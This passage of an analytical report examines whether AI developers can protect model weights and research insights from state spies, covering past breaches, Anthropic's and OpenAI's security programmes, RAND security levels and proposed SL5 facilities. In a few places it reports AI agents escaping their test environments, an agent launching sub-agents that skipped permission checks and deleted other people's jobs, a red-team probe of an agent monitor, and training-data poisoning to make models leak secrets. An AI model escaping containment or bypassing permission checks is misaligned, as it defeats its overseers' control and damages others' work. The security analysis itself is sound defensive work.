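| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Unknown | Hidden changes to software as the company built it | Disputed |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Unknown | Deep knowledge of login systems | Decisive for the damage |
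| Microsoft email, 2023–24 | Guessed password | Little beyond patience and disguise | Decisive |
| F5, 2025 | Not disclosed | Unclear | Unclear |

There is no public proof in any of the six cases that the attackers got in by a method only a state could use. Neglect was decisive in both Microsoft cases and made the Saudi operation easier. But how the attackers got in is unknown or undisclosed in three cases, and they may have used their best methods in those.

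The courts did not settle how careless SolarWinds was. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over what they told investors about the company's security. It dropped the case in November 2025 "in the exercise of its discretion", according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025).

Basic security practices would have blocked the methods used in most of these attacks, but a state that finds an easy method blocked can try a harder one. A hardware login key on the test account, for instance, would have made the guessed password useless but would not have stopped forged tokens or a bribed manager. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen signing key, Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes.

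That response also shows that the defence had worked. The group had been able to open any mailbox it liked, but now it needed someone to click on a link. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of the group's network had forced it to use a simpler one in 2023, which was easier to recognise once investigators knew about it. A company can therefore push an intelligence service towards less effective methods even if it can't stop the attacks.

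### Less than a full effort

None of these companies seems to have faced everything a leading state could do. Microsoft describes the Midnight Blizzard attack as a "sustained, significant commitment" of the group's resources, but the group spent a few weeks guessing passwords, which is far below RAND's top grade of attack. Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox on the service but opened only a few hundred, probably to avoid detection.

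The SolarWinds attack comes closest to what RAND calls an OC5 operation. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in February 2021 that more than 1,000 engineers had probably worked on it, which is about the number RAND assumes for OC5. That was Microsoft's guess from the work it could see, and as a victim, Microsoft had a reason to make the attacker look formidable. Even if Smith was right, 1,000 people spread over 100 victims is an average of ten per victim, whereas a leading AI developer might be the only target of an operation that size.

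The record therefore gives little reason to expect a company to hold out against an operation that is a state's top priority. Rich and experienced companies lost valuable secrets to operations that look more like RAND's OC4 than a top-priority effort. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after a developer ran a crash security programme on its own, China could probably still steal the weights of a human-level AI if the theft were China's first priority. These cases are consistent with that estimate but can't confirm it, because none of the companies had made a crash effort to protect one small set of files.

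Some intruders also had enough time to copy a large AI model. Copying a 2-terabyte model at 10 megabits per second takes 18.5 days, and both groups that broke into Microsoft had longer than that. At 1 megabit per second it takes six months, and of the intrusions with a known length, only the one at SolarWinds lasted that long.

### The attacks nobody hears about

Public cases can make companies seem to lose to intelligence services more often than they do. A breach can become public through a leak, a lawsuit or a legal duty to report it, but a company that stops an attack often has nothing to announce. Suppose a company faces 100 serious state operations and stops 90. If half of the ten successful operations and one in 50 of the failed ones become public, people will hear of five breaches and about two successful defences, and the company will seem to lose most of the time.

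Missed breaches distort the record in the other direction. If 20 of the 90 operations the company thought it had stopped had succeeded unnoticed, its real failure rate would be 30%, but the public record would look almost the same.

There is good evidence that many breaches stay hidden. Of the more than two dozen companies that Operation Aurora targeted, only Google both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China. The Record's *Sen. Warner Says U.S. ‘Underestimate[s] and Underreport[s]’ on Russian Hacks* reports that Warner warned soon after the SolarWinds hack that several high-profile victims remained unidentified. Mandia told Congress that companies hesitate to share information because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity and a fall in their share price. He proposed a confidential reporting system like aviation's, in which pilots can report mistakes without punishment.

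These cases are therefore a better guide to how companies lose than to how often they lose. They may also overstate the role of neglect, because official investigators look for mistakes and can find some after any breach. The Cyber Safety Review Board partly avoided this problem by comparing Microsoft with its competitors, which already had several of the protections Microsoft lacked when the hackers struck. No public inquiry has made the same comparison for SolarWinds or F5.

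## How well AI developers are defended today

Anthropic admits that it can't protect its model weights from a leading intelligence service. It also says that no other frontier developer can, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The admission is good evidence about Anthropic's own security because it doesn't help the company sell its products, but the claim about its rivals is weaker evidence, since Anthropic can't inspect their networks.

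### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic calls its current protections, which took effect in May 2025, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The name resembles RAND's SL3, but ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and covers both theft and misuse of its models. Anthropic's report on ASL-3 described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, ASL-3 doesn't cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, or "sophisticated insiders".

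ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. The report defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Employees who meet this definition count as sophisticated regardless of skill, including an engineer who has never broken into anything but whose job involves running the model. The exclusion therefore applies to the employees who have the best chance of stealing the weights.

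Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why. One danger behind ASL-3 was that large numbers of people might get a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. They would more likely get it through a jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) than through theft, so a few employees who could steal the weights hardly changed the risk. This reasoning holds for amateurs seeking weapons but not for espionage, since an intelligence service needs only one employee who can steal the weights.

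RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand criminal gangs and insiders. Anthropic describes ASL-3 as covering the gangs but not insiders with access, so it falls short of SL3 in that respect.

### What the 2026 policy says about states

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February. Some people online have summarised it as saying that resisting state attackers is "unachievable" for a single company.

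Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the new version suggests in two places that the company may need outside help, but only one of them is about theft. There it quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. The other passage, which is about states as users of the model, says that some later safeguards, such as making models highly resistant to misuse by state-level actors, would probably be difficult or impossible for Anthropic to achieve alone.

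The larger change is in what Anthropic promises. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Version 3 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following on its own.

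RAND's levels appear only among the recommendations. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, recommends security roughly in line with SL4 once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It recommends the same security once a model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. At that point it also recommends that developers be protected against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

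Anthropic's own plan for a model that automates research is more modest. The company promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and to keep and analyse records of all its critical development work. It could do both without reaching SL4.

Its stated reason is that if one developer stopped to improve its protections while its competitors carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Anthropic does promise to delay its work if it has a model that automates research, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

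The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy leaves "almost no meaningful commitments" on model releases, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges for itself whether it has done so. The objection applies to security too, where a promise to reach SL4 by a certain date would at least give outsiders something to check.

### Two dates that don't fit

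Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends SL4 for a model that capable. It also aims to finish a broad hardening of its internal systems by 1 July 2027, and will count that goal as met if it makes "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list. Such a model could therefore exist several months before the hardening is finished, and Anthropic doesn't claim that this work will reach SL4.

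The Roadmap also shows that Anthropic finds it hard to isolate its work from the internet. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its moonshot projects from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on the hardening. It also said that after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

By October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security. Engineers mostly used it to measure how much the security slowed their work, and gave less attention to adding equally strong physical security. Anthropic says it will soon move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments. This is real progress since May, but the company is still far from working under extreme security every day.

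The second moonshot project deals with sabotage. Its prototype checks that a system's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had swapped in a different model. It wouldn't reveal a fault planted during training, because the check would use the altered weights as its reference.

### What the other developers promise

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The second International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

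Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended SL4, one of RAND's security levels, for a model that could fully automate the work of the company's AI researchers. Google DeepMind warned that one company's security does much less good if other companies don't do the same. xAI's 2025 framework set a standard of preventing theft by motivated non-state attackers. Meta promised in its framework to protect its most dangerous category of model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves Meta to decide what is practicable.

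OpenAI told Reuters in November 2026 that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, but it did not claim that an attack by a state would fail.

Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* in early 2025 that some companies acknowledge they can't yet stop sophisticated attackers and are working towards it, while others don't even aim to.

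### Walls, vetting and former spies

AI developers have copied some security practices from the intelligence services they worry about. Constantin, citing a Financial Times report, says OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

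OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It also says it vets employees strictly and monitors for insider risk.

People with this background know how a foreign service picks and approaches a target, which an ordinary corporate security team may not, but they no longer have an agency's secret files or legal powers. Closed rooms don't stop a spy whose job gives them a key. The man charged with planting the recorder at OpenAI was one of its own engineers.

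### Ten controls on the weights

Anthropic has published more detail about its technical defences than about its vetting. Its February report lists ten controls that protect the weights. The last column of the table is a judgement about what each control does not protect against.

| Control | What it does | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down any large transfer out of sensitive systems | Theft of small files |
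| Two-person approval | A second employee must approve access to the weights | A false request that looks routine |
| Approved software only | Staff devices refuse to run anything else | A flaw or backdoor in an approved program |
| Hardware login keys | Make stolen passwords useless on fake login pages | Taking over a device after its owner has logged in |
| Approved devices only | Keep unknown computers away from the weights | An infected company laptop |
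| Storage restrictions | Stop staff from saving weights outside the company's own storage | A flaw in the cloud provider's system |
| Hourly login for privileged accounts | Makes stolen access expire quickly | An intruder who stays on the machine |
| Separated networks | Make it harder to move from one system to another | A flaw in the links between them |
| Central monitoring | Looks for unusual activity across all systems | An intruder who behaves like an employee |
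| Location checks | Reject stolen credentials used from outside approved networks | An intruder already inside |

These controls would have blocked several of the methods that worked against larger companies, including the password guessing at Microsoft. Most of what remains in the last column is difficult for a criminal gang but fairly ordinary for a well-resourced state, which is consistent with what Anthropic says about which attackers it can and can't withstand.

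It is harder to judge how well the controls work in practice. Anthropic lists a limit on outgoing data but gives no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether copying a model would take days or months. In the August report, it added caveats to six of the ten controls, then redacted the caveats and didn't say which six controls they applied to. Withholding these details is sensible because an attacker would want them, but readers have to trust the company.

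Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect, partly because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies in quality. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive compared with other ways of copying a model as Anthropic checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder.

### The engineers who changed jobs

Anthropic and OpenAI both moved engineers to security work in 2026. The moves are easy to confuse because Anthropic disclosed its move in August, the same month OpenAI made its own.

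Anthropic began an effort to strengthen its defences in early April. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 31 August 2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

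The teams cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold the weights or customer data. They also set the company's computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. A default block is stronger than a limit on transfer speed because an intruder can send data only to destinations the company has already approved. Some clusters had presumably allowed outgoing traffic by default until then, almost a year after ASL-3 took effect.

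Reuters reports that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. The figure comes from one unnamed person and, unlike Anthropic's figure, has no accompanying list of what the engineers finished.

Both companies also had to deal with a new problem that summer, when it emerged that developers' own AI agents had left the test environments meant to contain them. Making those environments more secure should also help against spies, although some of the extra staff will have worked on the AI agent problem rather than on espionage.

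### Years of warnings at OpenAI

In the Reuters report, which NDTV published, five people familiar with the matter say that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to top executives and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

The most specific complaint is that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single collection, known as a monorepo, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The collection's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, widely used services for sharing code and messages. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal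 tools, which employees often modified.

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after a hacker broke into OpenAI's staff discussions that year. Reuters says the hacker took details about GPT-4, while OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed GPT-4 in those channels.

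The case of the engineer charged over the recorder shows how an insider might use a company's own search tools. According to a court filing, he used an AI tool built for OpenAI's employees to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers. Reuters reports that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for an AI startup there, but a job offer doesn't show that anyone told him to spy.

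OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate collections with strict access controls, and that the monorepo holds only part of its code and none of the model weights. It now reviews its internal tools regularly, under a chief information security officer who joined in October 2024.

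OpenAI's reply addresses the complaint about weights better than the one about methods. It refers only to "much of" the most sensitive work, and the word "now" suggests that the reviews are fairly new. The critics are unnamed, and former employees may have grievances, but OpenAI did not deny that the monorepo exists or that it was widely readable. The critics' account is probably right about 2022 to 2024, but it is less reliable for the period since August 2026, when the engineers had only just moved.

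### Who has checked

Most outside reviews of AI developers do not examine whether a spy could get in. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which covers the security of the model weights elsewhere. According to the August commentary, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new weaknesses, only some of which the company has fixed.

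Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a model able to automate research and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the risk for themselves. Anthropic also says it has tried to align its security broadly with common standards such as ISO 27001. Auditors who certify a company against that standard check that it manages security in an orderly way, but they don't try to break in with an intelligence service's methods.

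The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no developer an overall grade above C+ in its 2025 safety indexes. Those grades cover all kinds of safety policies, so they are weak evidence about security.

The most informative tests were ones the companies hadn't planned. In July 2026, according to Reuters, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there got into some internal systems, including the monorepo. In late October, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records.

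RAND's OC3 grade, which covers criminal gangs, assumes ten experienced professionals working for several months. Three people with a commercial AI model are well below that level, yet they reached a large part of OpenAI's code. If Cathedral's account is accurate, Anthropic's internal discussions were similarly exposed. Hacktron and Cathedral both sell security services and benefit from the publicity, but OpenAI confirmed the Hacktron case by thanking the researchers. Neither firm is reported to have reached any weights. The two break-ins suggest that the developers protect their algorithmic insights much less well than their weights.

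An incident at Anthropic shows that its monitoring could miss unauthorized access to its models. In April 2026 the company learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its suppliers had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access had been open for several weeks and had included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic closed it the day it received the tip, and nobody took any model weights.

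In the other incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped their permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic found out because of the damage, which someone quietly copying files would not have caused.

### Ladish's guess, three years on

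The most quoted outside estimate comes from Ladish's February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He made an "informed guess" that most labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with differences between companies. He had left Anthropic almost two years earlier and noted that he was describing the company from outside.

The estimate is old, and the developers have done a lot since then. Anthropic uses two-person approval and blocks outgoing traffic, and its security team had already grown quickly by the time he spoke. But the evidence from 2026 still fits his range. The company with the most detailed public account of its defences excludes the insiders that SL3 should stop, and a three-person team got into another leading company. Attackers have also improved, so a developer that hadn't strengthened its defences would now be easier to break into. A careful guess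 for late 2026 is that the best-defended companies are around SL3 for the weights and lower for code and internal discussions. There is no public evidence that any of them has reached SL4.

### Brundage's case against despair

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who conclude that defence against states is hopeless, or would slow AI research so much that it isn't worth trying. He agrees that attackers have enormous advantages and that companies can't protect everything, but he thinks companies can protect the weights.

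He first argues that the file's size makes the weights slow to copy out of a data centre with limited connections. Almost nobody needs the file itself, because customers and even most researchers only need to send the model requests and get answers. A developer could therefore keep the weights locked away, with equipment at both ends of each cable that lets through only certain kinds of data. Several people would have to approve moving the weights, and well-funded teams would repeatedly try to break in to test the defences.

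He points out that people already protect some secrets that are in constant use. Secure websites depend on a small number of private cryptographic keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and the keys' owners routinely keep them safe.

Comparing model weights to private keys is encouraging, but it makes AI developers look better defended than they are. A private key is tiny, never changes during its working life and does one simple job, so it can stay inside a single locked device. Weights have to be spread over many chips, and researchers keep changing them. A key's safety also depends on the company that holds it, as the hacking group Storm-0558 showed when it stole a signing key from Microsoft.

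Brundage would give up on protecting most algorithmic insights, which an employee can memorise and pass on in a sentence or two. He thinks losing them matters less than it seems, since a method is useful only to someone with the chips to turn it into good weights. Putting weights first is reasonable if a company has to choose, but it gives up a lot, because a state with plenty of chips could use stolen methods to improve every model it trains afterwards.

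His case is strongest against the view that nothing can work. He gives no example of a company that runs a frontier model the way he describes, and says the hardware features this requires were not ready for models of that size when he wrote.

### Why a company stops short

A developer can know that a security measure is worth taking and still have good business reasons not to take it. Suppose the measure costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 30. Society gains

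30 − 10 = 20

But suppose that only 6 of the loss would fall on the developer, and the other 24 on its users, on other companies and on the country. The developer's own gain is

6 − 10 = −4

so it would save money by doing nothing. The measure pays for the developer only if it would bear at least a third of the loss.

The developer could well bear only a small share of the harm from a theft. It still has its weights, and its customers may keep paying. Brundage notes that the public might never find out, in which case the company's reputation doesn't suffer either.

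The main drawback of stronger security is slower research. Brundage says no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that halved its pace of research for security would soon fall behind. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's whole budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

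Ordinary insurance does little to change this. An insurer that covers the developer's own losses would cut the premium by about 6 if the developer took the measure, which is still less than 10. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

Legal liability could do more. If courts made the developer pay for another 5 of other people's losses, its share would rise to 11 and the measure would be worth taking, with or without insurance. But the victims would have to prove that the attack on them used a stolen model, and an intelligence service would try to make that impossible.

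Large customers can also add to the developer's share. If banks and government departments refused to buy from a company without the measure, and this cost it 5 in profit, the total would again be 11. But customers mostly ask how a supplier protects customer data. They have less reason to care about the weights, because their theft doesn't directly hurt customers.

Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, now has to report serious incidents to investors. Suppose this rule would add 8 to its expected loss if it noticed every theft. If it would notice only half of them, the rule adds 4, which brings its total expected loss to 10, only just equal to the cost of the measure. The rule also gives companies a reason to look less hard for intruders, since they would then have less to report. Shareholders also want growth, and may not welcome a slowdown.

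Brundage suggests making security cheaper by sharing the work. If 6 of the 10 is research that five developers could pay for together, each pays

4 + 6 ÷ 5 = 5.2

which is less than the 6 it would save. This works for things like secure software that many companies can use. It doesn't work for slower research, which each company has to bear itself. A company loses less ground by slowing down if its rivals slow down too, and Anthropic's policy allows for that. If all its competitors at the frontier can show that they have contained the risk from their most capable models, it promises to match them, and to delay its own work until it does.

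## What defence against the strongest states would take, and who could provide it

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build a system at SL5, so it could only list the work that needed an early start. The list included a physical limit on the data leaving any network that holds weights, a sealed device that runs a model without giving up its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. RAND also recommended confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a chip that has proved what software it is running. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, notes that RAND recommends this for SL4 and SL5. Two fuller designs came out in 2026, one for a developer that is still training models and one for a site that only runs finished ones.

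### A network for training and research

The first design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out version 0.1. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though contributors do not necessarily endorse every requirement. The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It gives no prices and no lead time for any single item.

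The draft adds to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. It uses ten families of controls from that catalogue.

| Control family | An example of what the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Access control | Two people approve any operation on the weights |
| Configuration management | Only tested and signed code runs near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | AI chips prove their identity before exchanging data |
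| Physical protection | Interlocking double doors at every entrance |
| Program management | One insider-threat programme covers security, legal and personnel staff |
| Personnel security | Five levels of vetting, with repeat checks every 13 to 18 months |
| Acquisition | Contracts make chip makers build in security before they fix a design |
| Supply chain | The developer inspects hardware for tampering |
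| Communications protection | No connection to any outside network |
| Information integrity | Chips refuse unsigned software |

The developer would do its research on a network with no link to the internet. Inside that network, the weights would sit in smaller isolated zones called weight enclaves, each in a single building. A hardware device would cap the data leaving an enclave, so the cap would hold even if an intruder controlled every computer inside.

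The draft leaves the rate to the developer, who can work backwards from how long a theft should take. To make the theft of a 2-terabyte model last five years, the limit would be

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 100,000 bits per second

The limit allows about four pages of text a second, or 360,000 a day. That would be plenty for a research team, but a chatbot that sends ten million people ten pages a day would need nearly 300 times as much. The limit also needs a margin, because a thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would finish in 15 months.

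The draft treats this loss as acceptable because it concerns a developer whose models are close to automating AI research. Such a developer might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it.

The buildings would follow the American rules for rooms that hold top-level secrets, with no windows or wireless devices. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the racks holding the weights would need 100 decibels of shielding. This cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Only people with the highest of the five vetting levels could enter unescorted, and they would always have to enter in pairs.

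Researchers would lose a lot of flexibility. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because each program would first have to pass tests and be signed. If approval took one day, a researcher who tried 30 changes one after another would spend a month waiting. Less restricted experiments could run elsewhere on the isolated network, without direct access to the weights. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted drives.

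Some of the technology does not exist yet. An AI chip should be able to shut out the computer it is plugged into, in case an intruder controls that computer. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs do not try to resist physical attacks. They also want developers to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on the model, but admit that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. Meeting the target of 2028 or 2029 therefore depends on chip makers and on research that may not succeed.

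### A site that only runs finished models

The second design avoids many of these problems by handling only inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that rely on one-way data links, partitioning and formal verification.

A one-way link, or data diode, can carry data in only one direction. A simple version is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has nothing to transmit with, so no software flaw can make it send data back. It also can't confirm that a message has arrived, so the sender has to repeat messages or include extra data for correcting errors.

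An AI service needs one diode for requests and another for answers. An intruder can't send commands in through the outgoing diode, but stolen weights could still leave through it, so the site also needs a limit on outgoing data. In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) go further and give the user a terminal that runs the model itself and receives data but never sends it. They have applied for a patent on parts of the idea. This design would protect the user's secrets better than the developer's, because the developer would have to put its weights in every terminal.

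Partitioning divides the site into units that each do one job. The unit that reads requests doesn't hold the weights, and the unit that holds them has no connection to the outside. An intruder who breaks into one unit still has to get through the narrow link to the next.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit does what its specification says for every possible input. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The best-known example in software is seL4, the core of an operating system. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved about 8,700 lines of code correct with some 20 person-years of work. AI companies can have up to billions of lines. At the same rate, one billion lines would take

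1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,700 × 20 ≈ 2.3 million person-years

Better tools have made it less work to prove that software meets its specification than it was in 2009, but nobody can verify all of an AI company's systems. Proofs are practical in RAND's design because the critical parts of the site are very small. Even there, a proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the specification or tampering with the hardware.

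Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reached similar choices by listing the losses a site must prevent and then removing every feature it could do without. Their design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site, and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. They see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

### One request, from question to answer

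Suppose an official at an emergency agency asks a model to plan the evacuation of a town. This illustration of the request's route combines RAND's three techniques with rules from the SL5 Standard, and a real site might differ.

The official's computer encrypts the question so that only the secure site can read it, then sends it to an ordinary server outside. That server checks the account and puts the question in a queue. An intruder who controlled the server could delay or delete the question but not read it.

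The server then sends the question through the incoming diode to a small checking unit. This unit decrypts the question, accepts plain text up to a fixed length, and discards everything else. An attack using a malicious PDF would fail because the unit has no software that opens PDFs.

The text then goes to the AI chips. The weights arrived earlier on an encrypted drive, and the chips decrypt them only internally. Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) have studied this use of confidential computing, which can protect both the weights and what users type. A malicious sentence in the text could still mislead the model, but the model would have no web browser or email account to do harm with.

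Another unit removes the model's reasoning from the answer to save space, encrypts the rest for the official, and sends it out at the capped rate. At 100,000 bits per second, a ten-page answer takes 2.4 seconds. If 1,000 people ask for ten pages at the same moment, the last waits 40 minutes.

The official would notice several other differences from an ordinary chatbot.

| Ordinary service | Secure site |
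|---|---|
| The answer appears as the model writes it | The whole answer arrives later |
| The user can ask a follow-up at once | Each follow-up joins the queue |
| The model can search the web | The model can use only what the site already stores |
| The service can send pictures and video | These take very long under a tight cap |
| The developer can update the model overnight | Someone has to deliver and check a new copy |
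| Engineers can repair faults remotely | Someone has to enter the building |
| Staff can read suspicious conversations | Abuse detection has to run inside the site |

The site can't protect the answer once it is on the official's computer. It also can't reveal a fault that someone planted in the model during training.

### Whether anyone has built one

There is no public evidence that an SL5 site for frontier models exists. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a capable state's top-priority operations. He expects full-scale sites to cost tens of billions of dollars. In August 2026, RAND was still asking others to begin detailed design and build prototypes.

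RAND nevertheless says that its inference sites could use technology that exists today. This is consistent with its 2024 judgement, because a site with fixed software and a finished model is far easier to defend than a company that trains new models. But nobody has publicly tested the design, and RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for ordinary customers. The developer would also have to protect the weights before they reached the site.

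Estimates of how long the rest would take are rough. According to an online summary of Ladish's 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, SL5 could need five years of research and development. That work would end in 2029, about when the Task Force hopes to be ready. Nevo proposes a national effort over two to three years.

### Knowledge that fits in a conversation

Neither design does much to protect algorithmic insights, which are small enough to get past a cap on outgoing data. RAND's July 2026 study of these insights concluded that developers would need to protect their weights first and then add further measures. Its example of a short but valuable secret is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models. A researcher could give that mechanism away in a conversation at a party.

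Many people also need the knowledge to do their work, and they take it with them to their next employer. Lisa Thiergart, lead author of the SL5 Standard, says in her talk *Security* that stolen insights can also help an attacker plan sabotage, because they show how the company's systems work.

RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights, based on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts and a review of published cases. Six are not on its list of ways to steal weights: watching staff from outside, watching them from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, learning from former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The experts worried most about human intelligence. They thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, including exposed passwords and former employees.

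RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge into compartments so that few people know all of it. Suppose that a training method has ten parts, each known to a different team, and that each team independently has a 30% chance of containing a spy. The chance that at least one part leaks is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

but the chance that all ten leak is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Compartments limit what a spy can take, even if they do little to keep spies out. They help least with an idea that is too short to divide, and researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams.

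RAND's levels for insights get much more intrusive towards the top.

| Level | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; intrusion alarms |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | Formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Limits on travel; staff report relationships; false documents help trace leaks |
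| 5 | No remote work; nobody works across the top compartments; living quarters on site |

The experts agreed about the lower levels and about compartments, but disagreed about shielded rooms and similar physical measures. Specialists from intelligence mostly considered these measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost. Each group recommended what its own profession already does, so neither opinion settles whether the measures are needed.

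Secrecy may also delay rivals less than the effort it takes would suggest. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, devised a method of public-key encryption in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Three academics published the same method within five years of his discovery. A developer that moved its researchers into guarded quarters could likewise find that a rival had worked out the same idea independently. This is a reason to reserve the top security levels for the few insights that are both dangerous and hard to rediscover.

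### What a government can add

The SL5 Standard identifies several areas where a company may need the government's help, the most important of which is vetting. Companies can ask applicants to fill in a private version of the SF-86, the US security clearance form, and check the answers against lawful private sources. But they can't search intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has already approached the applicant. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff.

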